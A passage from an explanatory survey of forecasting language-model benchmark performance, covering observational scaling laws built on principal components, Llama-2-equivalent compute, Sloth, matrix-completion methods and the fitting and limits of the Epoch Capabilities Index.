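The values of β and α depend on the task but not on the family, so a forecaster can fit them to models from many families at once. Substituting the second equation into the third gives

logit(target score) ≈ (β · θ) × log(C) + (β · ν + α),

which is the older compute curve, with a separate slope and intercept for each family. The observational law therefore agrees with the compute curves of individual families and explains why they differ.

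Ruan and colleagues found that compute correlates most strongly with PC-1 and more weakly with PC-2 and PC-3. *AI Cartography* (2026) similarly reports that the general factor rises strongly with model size, while factors specific to one benchmark rise unevenly or hardly at all. This makes it harder to infer a specialized skill from a training budget. It matters less for a model that has already been tested on the standard benchmarks, because its factor scores are calculated from its results.

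### From a table of scores to a forecast

The curve that Ruan and colleagues fit is slightly more general than the third equation:

E = h × sigmoid(β · S + α)

E is the error rate on the target task, or one minus the score. The parameter h is the highest possible error rate, which they restrict to between 0.8 and 1. A value of 0.8 means even the weakest models get 20% of the problems right, for instance by guessing. In most of their experiments the best value was 1, which leaves the plain sigmoid. Using scores instead of errors only reverses the signs of β and α.

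The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Collect the models' scores on the standard benchmarks and fill any gaps using PC-1.
2. Subtract each benchmark's mean and extract the first three components. Ruan and colleagues do not also divide by the standard deviation, because the scores already run from 0 to 1.
3. Obtain the same models' scores on the target task and put them on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. Find the β, α and h that minimize the squared gaps between the curve and the observed results.
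5. For a new model, calculate S from its benchmark scores, using the means and weights from step 2, and read the forecast off the curve.

Since each component is a weighted sum of benchmark scores, the result can also be written as a formula in those scores. Ruan and colleagues published such formulas for all their main tasks. For GSM8K with chain-of-thought prompting, where the model writes out its reasoning before answering, the formula is

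logit(score) = 5.03 MMLU + 2.04 ARC-C − 0.10 HellaSwag + 0.96 Winogrande + 1.75 TruthfulQA − 2.39 XWinograd + 2.58 HumanEval − 4.77.

The inputs here exclude GSM8K, since including it would have made the prediction trivial. Llama-2 70B's benchmark scores give a logit of 0.42, which the sigmoid converts to a predicted score of 60%.

Benchmark scores cannot exceed 100%, so the weighted sums in these formulas also have a maximum. The formula for GSM8K without chain-of-thought has only positive weights, so its prediction is highest for a model with perfect scores on all seven inputs. That model would have a logit of 1.04, which corresponds to a predicted score of 74%. PC-1 has a wider range than any single benchmark, and Ruan and colleagues found that it distinguished models across at least five orders of magnitude of compute. But once the models of interest have saturated the input benchmarks,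 PC-1 stops being useful and a forecaster needs harder ones.

### Converting capability into Llama-2 compute

The number β · S + α is enough for a prediction, but a value of 0.42 means little to a reader. Ruan and colleagues therefore convert it into the amount of compute that a Llama-2 model would need to perform equally well. Writing P for β · S + α, they fit a straight line to the Llama-2 models,

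P = w × log(C) + b,

and then solve it for compute, so that any model with capability P has

log(Llama-2-equivalent compute) = (P − b) / w.

On the GSM8K task with chain-of-thought, w is 2.04 per tenfold increase in compute and b is −5.53, with compute in units of 10^21 operations. Applying the published formula to three models' benchmark scores gives the following results.

| Model | Actual training compute | Predicted GSM8K score | Llama-2-equivalent compute |
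|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 8.4 × 10^23 | 60% | 8.2 × 10^23 |
| Mistral 7B | Not listed | 48% | 4.7 × 10^23 |
| Phi-2 | 2.3 × 10^22 | 69% | 1.3 × 10^24 |

Mistral 7B performs about as well on this task as a Llama-2 model with 40 billion parameters would. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, performs as well as a Llama-2 model trained with 56 times as much compute would. This is partly because Phi-2 learned from synthetic text, and its training compute does not include the compute used to generate that text.

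With this conversion, if one model is ten times further along the horizontal axis than another, a Llama-2 model would need ten times as much compute to match the first as to match the second. The predictions stay the same, because the conversion only relabels the axis.

However, equivalent compute is specific to the target task, because each task has its own β. On three-digit subtraction, Phi-2's equivalent compute is only 8.4 × 10^22, the same as the actual compute of Llama-2 7B, so the larger figure is not a measure of Phi-2's general level. The conversion also depends on a line through just three Llama-2 models, and it extrapolates that line for anything stronger than Llama-2 70B.

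### How a small error in the slope changes the forecast

A simpler case with a single factor shows how much the forecast depends on the slope. Suppose the true relationship is

logit(score) = S − 2.

A model at S = 0 has a logit of −2 and scores 12%. A model at S = 1 scores 27%. For a future model at S = 4, the logit is +2 and the curve predicts 88%.

A forecaster who has only models between S = 0 and S = 1 can estimate the curve's height in the middle of that range more precisely than its slope. The results below are for curves that pass through the same point at S = 0.5 but have a slope of 0.8 or 1.2 instead of 1.

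| Slope | Score at S = 0 | Score at S = 0.5 | Score at S = 1 | Forecast at S = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13% | 18% | 25% | 79% |
| 1.0 | 12% | 18% | 27% | 88% |
| 1.2 | 11% | 18% | 29% | 94% |

Where the forecaster has data, the other two curves are within two percentage points of the true one, but at S = 4 they are 15 points apart. Ordinary noise is enough to hide the small differences in the range with data. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) notes that scores can change by 1 to 3 points when an evaluator repeats a test with identical prompts, and by more than 5 points when the evaluator uses different testing software.

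The problem is much worse near the floor. Suppose the test has 100 problems, and a model at S = −2 solves two of them while a model at S = −1 solves five. A line through the logits of their scores predicts 86% at S = 4. If the weaker model had solved one more problem and the stronger model one fewer, the forecast would be 16%. With the opposite change, it would be above 99%.

Using many models helps because their errors partly cancel out, but models that score close to zero add little information about the slope. Ruan and colleagues calculated 95% confidence intervals for some of their forecasts, and the observed scores fell inside them. These intervals could be wide when few models scored above chance, as with a Persian question-answering task. The intervals are reliable only if the sigmoid is the right shape and β stays the same for future models.

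Small errors in the inputs can also change the forecast substantially. In the formula for three-digit subtraction, the weight on XWinograd, a multilingual test of common-sense reasoning with no obvious connection to subtraction, is 34.27. Five extra percentage points on XWinograd would raise the logit by 1.7, enough to turn a forecast of 50% into 85%. A different version of the testing software could change the XWinograd score by that much. Such a large weight probably reflects the particular models in the sample more than a real link between the two skills.

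### Predicting stronger models from weaker ones

For their main test, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to the 47 of their 77 base models that used no more training compute than Llama-2 7B (8.4 × 10^22 operations), then predicted the scores of the other 30. They also used only those 47 models to impute missing scores and compute the components, so the test models could not influence the forecast. They compared the mean squared error with that of two similar curves, one using training compute in place of the factors and the other using the number of parameters.

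Ruan and colleagues chose target tasks that seemed especially hard to predict. In 2022, Wei and colleagues had described some abilities as "emergent" because small models showed almost no sign of them and they appeared quite suddenly in larger ones. Four tasks that tested such abilities, all from a large collection called BIG-Bench, became the main test. For the two arithmetic tasks, Ruan and colleagues lowered the compute limit for the models used for fitting to a quarter of its usual value, because otherwise too many of those models would already have had nearly perfect scores.

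On all four tasks, the curves based on the factors predicted the stronger models' performance much more accurately than those based on compute. Curves based on the number of parameters also did much worse. The fitted curves help explain why some of these abilities had seemed to appear suddenly. The figures below follow from the published slopes and intercepts.

| Task | Llama-2-equivalent compute at a score of 50% | Increase in compute that takes the score from 12% to 88% |
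|---|---|---|
| Three-digit subtraction | 4.2 × 10^22 | 5-fold |
| Two-digit multiplication | 1.0 × 10^23 | 63-fold |
| Unscrambling words | 1.1 × 10^24 | 100-fold |
| Persian question answering | 4.3 × 10^24 | 53-fold |

For subtraction, almost all of the rise happens within a fivefold increase in compute, which is about the gap between Llama-2 13B and Llama-2 70B. A researcher with one model on each side of such a rise would see a jump. With dozens of models from different families, some fall in between and reveal the curve.

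The forecast did not match the actual trend on another BIG-Bench task, transliteration into the phonetic alphabet, although it was still better than the forecast from compute. Ruan and colleagues suggest that their benchmarks did not adequately cover the skills this task requires. This explanation is plausible, and it would apply to any target task whose main skill the input benchmarks do not measure.

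The comparison with compute also depends on whether the baseline pools model families, because families differ so much in compute efficiency. When Ruan and colleagues fitted compute curves to one family at a time, the curves usually needed at least five models to extrapolate accurately. Even then, the forecasts for each of the two families they tried, Qwen1.5 and OPT, were accurate on one task and failed on another.

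Dividing the models by compute makes the test easier than it may appear, because the weaker group, which was used for fitting, included at least one model that was already strong on some tasks. Phi-2 was in that group because it used little compute, yet the GSM8K formula puts it above Llama-2 70B. Ruan and colleagues also divided the models by their score on the target task, which requires predicting strong performance from weak performance alone. They repeated the test with between 5% and 60% of the models held back. In seven of the eight combinations of emergent task and dividing method, three components had a much lower overall error than compute or model size.

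Three components were also the most reliable choice overall when one to four were compared. The general factor alone was not enough for these predictions, even though it explained nearly 80% of the variance in the benchmarks. A component that explains little of that variance can still make a large difference to predictions for one target task. On subtraction, the fitted weight on PC-3 is more than six times the weight on PC-1, although PC-3 varies much less between models.

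### Forecasting the gain from chain-of-thought

The same method can predict how much a prompting technique will help stronger models. A forecaster fits one curve to scores without the technique and another to scores with it. The gap between the curves is the predicted gain.

Ruan and colleagues tested three ways of prompting on GSM8K. In the first, the model answered without written reasoning. In the second, it saw eight worked examples and wrote out its reasoning. The third, self-consistency, sampled five such chains of reasoning and combined their final answers. The paper's published curves give the following predictions at the compute of the smallest and largest Llama-2 models.

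| Prompting method | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 17% |
| Chain-of-thought | 17% | 61% |
| Chain-of-thought with self-consistency | 18% | 66% |

The gain from chain-of-thought grows with model size from about 10 percentage points to 44, while self-consistency adds only another 1 to 5. Testing only small models would have greatly underestimated the gain for larger ones. This matters for safety testing because a model's measured ability depends on elicitation, and a forecast based on direct answers would miss most of this improvement.

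The factors predicted the larger models' scores well under all three methods, while compute was less reliable. But on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult BIG-Bench tasks, compute also gave reasonable forecasts, both with and without chain-of-thought. Ruan and colleagues think averaging over many tasks may have removed much of the noise. The factors still had an advantage for the Phi models, which performed much better than expected from their compute. So using factors instead of compute seems to help most when the target is a single task or the models were trained in very different ways.

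### Preregistered predictions

If researchers can already see the held-out results, they might unintentionally choose a method that happens to work on those models. To guard against this, Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and promised to check them on future models. By 1 September, they had collected 20 new base models from eight families, including Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 405B, which was then among the most capable open models.

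The predictions for the emergent tasks held up, including for Llama 3.1 405B. The GSM8K forecasts were reasonable with chain-of-thought and self-consistency, but the researchers called them "a bit off" for direct answers. The forecasts still followed the general trend and were more accurate than those based on compute.

This is the study's best evidence that the curves also apply to models they were not fitted to. Each prediction used the new model's own scores on the standard benchmarks, so the test shows that β and α remained valid for four months, but not that anyone could have predicted in May how capable the new models would be. The new models also came before OpenAI's o1-preview, so the test does not cover systems trained to reason at length.

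Ruan and colleagues also applied the method to three harder benchmarks, GPQA, MATH and BIG-Bench Hard. The forecasts were again reasonable and better than those based on compute, but the fitting set had to include more capable models because the weaker ones scored too close to chance. They left out IFEval, a test of following instructions, and MuSR, a test of multistep reasoning, because existing open models had not yet achieved meaningful scores on them. The method has little data to extrapolate from until models begin to improve on a benchmark.

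The law also assumes that models have not seen the benchmark problems during training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that training on test tasks can make scores on those tasks appear more predictable, while differences between older and newer models confuse the comparison. A close fit to published scores is therefore not enough to show that the factors measure the underlying skill.

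### Choosing 12 models instead of 47

Standard benchmark scores are often available for free, but a forecaster may have to pay to run every model on the target task. Ruan and colleagues reduce this cost by running only the models that should determine the curve most precisely. They choose these models by V-optimality, which minimizes the expected prediction error across all the models, assuming a linear relationship.

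With only one factor, the quantity to minimize is

(sum of S² over all models) / (sum of S² over the chosen models).

Suppose five models have factor scores of −3, −1, 0, 1 and 3, so the sum of squares is 20. Dividing this by the sum of squares for the chosen models gives 20 / 2, or 10, for the two models at −1 and 1, and 20 / 18, or about 1.1, for the two at −3 and 3. The models farther apart are better because errors in their results tilt the fit less. With three factors, the chosen models also have to differ in their strengths, for instance by including some that are unusually good at programming.

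The calculation uses only the factor scores, so a forecaster can choose the models before running any of them on the target task. To keep the selection simple, Ruan and colleagues include or exclude whole families and search every combination. In their test on GSM8K, curves fitted to 12 of the 47 weaker models captured the trends for all three prompting methods. Random selections did much worse, even with 16 models.

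For general use, they recommend a set of 12 models: three Llama-2, two Llama-3, three DeepSeek-Coder and four Falcon. The set covers weak and strong models as well as programming specialists. It dates from 2024, so a forecaster studying current frontier models would need to repeat the selection with newer ones. A small set also gives less data for checking whether the curve has the wrong shape.

### Predicting models before anyone trains them

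The observational law needs a new model's benchmark scores, which is inconvenient for a developer deciding whether to train the model at all. To remove this requirement, Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, bring the training inputs back into the prediction. Each of a model's hidden skills depends on its number of parameters and the number of tokens in its training text:

skill = a + b₁ log(parameters) + b₂ log(tokens) + b₃ log(parameters) × log(tokens)

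An S-shaped curve then converts a weighted sum of skills into each benchmark score. The starting level a differs between families, but b₁, b₂ and b₃ are the same for all families. A better training recipe therefore raises the whole skill curve without changing how quickly skill grows. This means one small model is enough to estimate a family's starting level, whereas estimating a separate slope for each family would require several models per family.

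Treating parameters and tokens separately can also show that their effects differ between skills. Maia Polo and colleagues found that the skill they call reasoning depended mainly on the number of parameters, while the one they call knowledge depended strongly on both parameters and tokens. A law that uses only total compute cannot represent this difference.

The Sloth paper tested the method on 12 benchmarks by holding out all but the smallest model in one family at a time and predicting the larger models' scores. Sloth often, but not always, had lower errors than the alternatives, which included compute curves and a version of Ruan and colleagues' components predicted from compute. Those components are normally calculated from the new model's actual benchmark scores, so the comparison doesn't show that Sloth is the better choice when those scores are available.

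Maia Polo and colleagues also used the predicted skills of Llama-3 70B to forecast its HumanEval score, leaving that model out when they fitted the skills. The forecast was fairly accurate. But Sloth usually needs data from at least one model in the same family, as well as parameter and token counts that many developers keep secret. Its most flexible version learns the shape of the curve with a small neural network, which can fit existing models closely but may fail on a model very different from them. The plain sigmoid is less flexible, but its behaviour beyond the data is known in advance.

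Kearns's structured capabilities model, which accounts separately for model size and measurement error, also requires parameter counts. It predicted held-out tasks better than principal components did in a test on 4,395 open models and 19 kinds of BIG-Bench Hard task. Those tasks all came from one benchmark, so the advantage may be smaller for a very different target.

### Filling in the score matrix directly

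A forecaster can also treat a target task's missing scores as gaps to fill in a table of models and tasks, without fitting a separate curve for each target. *Collaborative Performance Prediction for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) borrows a method from recommendation systems, which predict a customer's rating of a film from the ratings of similar customers. The method gives each model and each task a short list of hidden numbers. To predict a score, the basic version multiplies each of the model's numbers by the task's corresponding number and adds up the products. A second version replaces this calculation with a neural network, which can also take in facts such as the model's size or the ability a task is meant to test.

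Zhang and colleagues assembled a table of 72 models and 29 tasks in which 56% of the cells had scores. Using only those scores, they predicted a model's exact rank on a task 45% of the time and came within two places 84% of the time. On HELM's core leaderboard, which had 68 models and 16 tasks, they used half the scores to predict the other half. There they predicted the exact rank 10% of the time and came within two places 39% of the time. The neural network was more accurate than the basic method, and adding facts about the models and tasks improved accuracy further. They also report that they predicted large models' performance from small models significantly more accurately than scaling laws did.

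The wide gap between the two tables makes the method's general accuracy hard to judge. Predicting randomly hidden cells is also easier than forecasting a new generation of models, because the forecaster can use scores from a model's contemporaries. A model that has not been tested has no scores to learn from, so the prediction would have to rely on the model's design. The method is better suited to estimating which expensive tests are worth running on an existing model than to predicting the scores of a model several years away.

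*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* develops this use with 84 models and 133 benchmarks. Two dimensions describe most of the structure in its table, which is consistent with the small number of factors found in other collections. The paper aims to predict a model's approximate score on a benchmark, which is sensible given how much scores vary with testing conditions. But a safety evaluator needs more precision to tell whether a model has just crossed a threshold.

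*Where is Physical RSI capability from?* (2026) makes even fewer assumptions about the curve. It examines six AI systems that try to improve their performance on physical tasks over repeated rounds. A plain average of four public capability measures ranked the systems in the same order as their best scores by round 17. For every pair of systems, a statistical model fitted to the other four also correctly predicted which of the two would reach a set level of progress first. These are good results for such simple inputs, but six systems is a very small sample, and predicting their order is much easier than predicting their scores.

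## Building one scale from incomplete scores: the Epoch Capabilities Index

Once the leading models saturate the standard benchmarks, a forecaster who uses an observational scaling law has to switch to harder ones. Older models usually have no scores on these, so the new factor is on a different scale from the old one. Evaluators rarely fill the gaps, because there is little reason to pay to run GPT-5 on grade-school arithmetic, or a weak model from 2023 on research mathematics that it would fail.

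Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, propose a way to put old and new models on one scale without filling in missing scores. Their data consist of 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 scores in a complete table. Google DeepMind funded the work, and two of the five authors work there. Epoch AI uses the same method for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it describes as its own independent product.

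### How overlapping scores connect old and new models

Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through another model that took a test in common with each. Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy test, model B scores 88% on the easy test and 12% on a hard one, and model C scores 50% on the hard test. In logits, A and B score 0 and +2 on the easy test, and B and C score −2 and 0 on the hard test. If a logit represents the same amount of ability on both tests, B is two units above A and C is two units above B, so C is four units above A. The hard test is also four units harder than the easy one, because B's score drops from +2 to −2.

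In practice, a logit represents more ability on some tests than on others, so each test also needs its own slope. The example would then have five free numbers to estimate from four scores, and many answers would fit perfectly. Scores from additional models that took both tests would narrow these to one. Ho and colleagues therefore leave out any model with three or fewer scores. They estimate 253 free numbers from their full data, with about five scores for each.

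### Capability, difficulty and slope

The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

score = sigmoid(α × (C − D)).

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. When they are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope α depends on how much the benchmark's problems differ in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, α is large, because models go from solving almost none of them to almost all within a small range of C.

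Take an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4. The capabilities in this table are Ho and colleagues' estimates.

| Model | Capability C | α × (C − D) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | −3.60 | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | −2.92 | 5% |
| o1 (high setting) | 2.28 | −0.88 | 29% |
| GPT-5 (high setting) | 2.65 | +0.60 | 65% |

This benchmark barely distinguishes GPT-4 from GPT-4o. An easier benchmark, with a difficulty of 1.5 and the same slope, would separate them better, with scores of 60% and 75%. But GPT-5 would score 99% on the easier one, so a scale that covers all four models needs both benchmarks.

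Ho and colleagues compare their model to item response theory, a statistical method that places test-takers and questions on one scale. The model is also closely related to the observational scaling law. Multiplying out the bracket gives αC − αD, which is the earlier curve with a single factor, α in place of β, and −αD in place of the intercept. However, one fit now estimates the capabilities and all the curves together, whereas Ruan and colleagues calculated the factors first. Because each benchmark has its own difficulty inside the sigmoid, a mixture of easy and hard tests need not produce a spurious second factor, though it can in a principal component analysis of raw percentages.

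The equation includes neither training compute nor release dates, so a steady rise in capability over time would be a finding about the models rather than an assumption of the method.

### Fitting the numbers

The fit starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. A standard least-squares routine then adjusts them to minimize

the sum of (actual score − expected score)² over all known scores, plus a penalty.

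Empty cells do not enter the sum, so missing scores need no imputation. The penalty, known as L2 regularisation, grows with the squares of the estimates and keeps them from becoming extreme. Without it, a model that scored 0% on every test would have no finite capability estimate, because lowering C would always bring its expected scores closer to zero. Ho and colleagues set the strength of the penalty to 0.1. The whole calculation takes a few seconds.

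Because the fit measures errors in scores and not in logits, the difference between 1% and 2% hardly affects it. At a given point on the curve, a small increase in C raises the expected score at a rate of

α × score × (1 − score).

This rate is about 13 times higher at a score of 50% than at 98%. A model's estimated capability therefore depends mostly on the benchmarks where its score is in the middle of the range, especially those with steep slopes. Harder benchmarks become more informative as models improve, without anyone assigning them more weight.

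### Choosing the origin and the unit

The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the expected scores, because they depend on the difference between capability and difficulty. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope doesn't change them either. Ho and colleagues set the zero point and unit by giving one benchmark, the common-sense reasoning test WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

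GPT-5's capability of 2.65 is therefore hard to interpret by itself. Ho and colleagues suggest, among other options, using the gap between two familiar models for comparison. GPT-5 is 1.05 units above GPT-4, and o1-mini, at 2.16, is about half that distance above GPT-4.

The ECI rescales the numbers so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. In the paper's table those models score 1.81 and 2.65, so one unit there corresponds to about 24 ECI points. On the ECI scale, the invented benchmark would have a difficulty of about 146. The same conversion gives GPT-4o an ECI of 129.0, close to the 128.8 that Epoch AI published for its first version in September 2026. The conversion is approximate because the two fits use different data.

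Epoch AI calls the scale linear, meaning that a gain of 10 points should in theory be equally impressive from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. More precisely, a gain of 10 points always adds the same number of logits to the expected score on a given benchmark. This assumes that the sigmoid is the right curve, and a different S-shaped curve fitted to the same data would give different distances between models. Other measures of capability may not rise linearly with the index. When Epoch AI launched it, five more points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete, measured in human working time.

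### How well one number reproduces the scores

Ho and colleagues checked the fit by comparing actual scores with the scores the equation gives. The average R², the share of a benchmark's variance that the fit explains, was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. If a benchmark's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, typical errors would be about 11 and 9 points, respectively. The researchers had fitted the equation to these same scores, so errors on new ones would probably be larger. The averages also leave out the benchmarks with the fewest scores, where forecasters would most want help.

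Some of the errors follow a pattern by developer. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests bug fixing in software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted from its capability and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues consider this weak evidence that Anthropic optimizes its models more for code, and Google DeepMind more for tasks that combine text with other media. The pattern resembles the "Claudiness" component, but that component came from essentially the same data, so the results are not independent.

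An earlier edition of the index from Epoch AI contains some large gaps between models that are almost level overall.

| Benchmark | Model | ECI | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Falcon-180B | 114.0 | 54% |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 113.6 | 84% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | Claude Opus 4.1 | 138.6 | 40% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | o3-mini (medium setting) | 138.6 | 64% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025) | 138.6 | 73% |
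| FrontierMath | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (up to 32,000 reasoning tokens) | 142.5 | 10% |
| FrontierMath | GPT-5 mini (medium setting) | 142.0 | 19% |

A forecaster who knew only the ECI would have predicted the same OTIS Mock AIME score for the middle three models, but their actual scores differ by up to 33 points. The gap may reflect the use of extended reasoning as well as differences between developers. Claude Opus 4.1 did not use extended reasoning in this comparison. When allowed up to 27,000 tokens for it, the model scored 69% on the test and its ECI rose by two points. The extra reasoning helped much more on competition mathematics than on the average benchmark.

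A highly specialized model may have a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field, so Epoch AI also calculates domain-specific ECIs for mathematics, software engineering and cyber. Each requires at least two scores in the domain. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. The mathematics and software engineering ECIs use only benchmarks from the general index, while the Cyber ECI also includes others. With only two scores, a domain-specific value can depend heavily on one unusual result.

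### How the choice of benchmarks shapes the scale

The fit treats each benchmark score as one observation, however many questions it is based on. A model's average over MMLU's roughly 16,000 questions counts as much as its score on a test with a few dozen. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would therefore double the weight of its questions. Fitting question-level results would avoid this, but many benchmarks don't have them available.

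Near-duplicate benchmarks have the same effect as splitting one benchmark into several. If evaluators publish five similar coding benchmarks and one on laboratory planning, the scale will mostly reflect coding. Ho and colleagues think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. A user who distrusts the selection can refit the statistical model to a different set of benchmarks or give some more weight, as long as enough AI models have been tested on more than one of them.

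According to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, Anthropic began publishing its own version, the "Anthropic ECI", with Claude Mythos Preview, in the system cards that document its models. It uses the same method but adds Anthropic's internal benchmarks. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the organisation, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so values on the two scales are not directly comparable.

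Difficulty is hardest to estimate for new benchmarks, because most models score near zero on them. Suppose a model with a capability of 2.65 scores 2% on a new test. The difficulty is 3.1 if the slope is 8 and 4.6 if the slope is 2, and it is hard to tell which is right from scores near zero. If frontier capability grows by 0.55 units a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, the best models would reach 50% in less than one year with the steeper slope and in about three and a half years with the shallower one. Ho and colleagues think their difficulties for the newest benchmarks are somewhat too high. If so, forecasts based on them would give dates that are too late, which is more dangerous than dates that are too early when the benchmark tests a hazardous skill.

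A test's lower and upper limits can also distort the fit. The basic equation assumes that scores run from 0% to 100%, but a model that guesses on a four-option test will get about 25%. The equation would place that model's capability only 1.1/α below the test's difficulty, even if the model knew nothing. At the other end, if 10% of the answers in the key are wrong, even a perfect model would score near 90%, and the equation would underestimate its capability.

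Developers can influence the scores too. They may publish only their best results. Epoch AI counters this by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards that report results regardless of the outcome. Training models to do well on particular benchmarks is harder to correct for. Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, the index may understate how far those models are behind proprietary ones.

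### The index in 2026

By June 2026, the ECI used 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI, and ranked 198 models, according to the technology news site ProPakistani. A model needs scores on at least four benchmarks to be included. Every score has to be on a scale from 0 to 1, which rules out leaderboards that use Elo, the rating system for chess players.

In Epoch AI's table from early September 2026, the leading models were very close together.

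| Model | Release | ECI | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |

The differences between these models are much smaller than the uncertainty about each of them. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on the ECI has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. Some of those changes probably reflect noise as much as progress. In November 2026, Zvi reported in *AI #195*, an issue of his newsletter, that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 on the index.

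The intervals are wider at the frontier than just below it, probably because the strongest models have saturated many of the tests that separated their predecessors. The interval for Claude Fable 5 spans 6.4 points, or more than five months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year, while the interval for o1 spans only 2.8. The models most likely to cross a dangerous capability threshold first are therefore harder to place than slightly older ones. Intervals for weak models can be even wider. StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B, a small model from 2023, has an ECI of 54, with an interval from 33 to 72.

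Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no confidence interval, because their scores are fixed by definition. Any error in measuring either of them shifts or stretches the scale for all the other models.

A model's ECI can also change without new tests of that model, because Epoch AI refits the whole index when it adds data. The table compares the September 2026 values with those from an edition whose most recent model came out in September 2025.

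| Model | Earlier edition | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 126.2 | +0.5 |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 134.9 | 140.6 | +5.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 142.5 | 146.9 | +4.4 |
| o3 | 144.3 | 147.1 | +2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 146.2 | 145.8 | −0.4 |

Some of these changes are larger than the slight shifts that Epoch AI says refitting may cause. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained as much as the frontier gains in about four months, and both it and o3 overtook Gemini 2.5 Pro. Refitting is only part of the explanation. These models may also have new scores, and the earlier edition gave separate values for different reasoning settings (the table uses the highest), whereas the newer one combines each model's best results. Other values have been more stable. For example, Gemini 3 Pro had an ECI of 154.0 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and 153.1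 in the September table.

A forecaster should therefore take all values from the same edition. A developer that used an ECI value to trigger additional safety tests would also have to specify the edition, because a refit alone could move a model across the threshold.

### Four abilities and human test-takers

Researchers have also fitted the index with Bayesian methods, which give a range of plausible values for each number instead of a single best estimate. An extension from August 2026 uses these methods to estimate four capabilities instead of one, and includes groups of people as test-takers alongside the models.

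Human scores are difficult to fit on one scale. Average people score 77% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and almost 100% on VPCT, the test of predicting physical events. But on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, highly skilled people from outside the relevant field score 22%, slightly worse than guessing. Many models show the opposite pattern, and a single capability ranking can't put people above these models on the puzzles and below them on the science questions.

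In the extension, each test-taker has four abilities θ₁ to θ₄, and each benchmark has four positive loadings λ₁ to λ₄, a difficulty d and a guessing floor g:

expected score = g + (1 − g) × sigmoid(λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + λ₃θ₃ + λ₄θ₄ − d)

The abilities are added together, so strength in one can compensate for weakness in another. On a test with four options per question, g is 0.25, which corrects the simpler equation's problem with guessing.

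The scores alone were not enough to determine the four abilities. Only 6% of the table was full, and repeated runs of the fit arrived at different sets of abilities. The researchers therefore added two assumptions. One is that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything, and committees at least as good as their members. The other, which the data can override, is that each new model in a product line tends to improve on the last. With both assumptions, all the runs found the same four abilities:

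- fluid intelligence, which depends mainly on visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI and VPCT
- scientific knowledge and reasoning, which includes GPQA, FrontierMath and WMDP, a set of questions on hazardous knowledge
- agentic capabilities, based on long tasks such as software engineering
- "legacy QA", based on older question-answering tests.

The four-ability version predicted left-out scores much better than a single scale did. But that comparison included human scores and puzzles that people find easy, which a single scale cannot fit. The gain could be much smaller for a forecaster interested only in AI models.

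The comparisons with people also need care. On scientific knowledge and reasoning, the fit places every model since 2023 above all the human groups, including committees of experts. The researchers attribute this ranking to tests that reward broad recall more than the ability to do research. On WMDP's chemistry questions, experts score 43% and the best model 81%. On agentic capabilities, four of the ten runs placed the human groups much lower than the other six did, although both placements fitted the scores equally well. For legacy QA, frontier models have no scores on the tests that define the ability most clearly, so the placement of recent models depends largely on the assumption about product lines.

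## Extrapolating the factor over time

Next year's best model has no benchmark scores yet, so a forecaster must first predict its score on the general factor. Forecasters usually draw a line through past progress on the factor and extend it to the date of interest. They then use a sigmoid to convert the predicted factor score into a score on the target task.

### A line, then a curve

Pimpale and colleagues use two equations:

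factor = c × date + d

target score = sigmoid(e × factor + f)

The forecaster estimates c and d from the release dates and factor scores of past models, and e and f from their factor scores and target scores. The logarithm of training compute can replace the date in the first equation.

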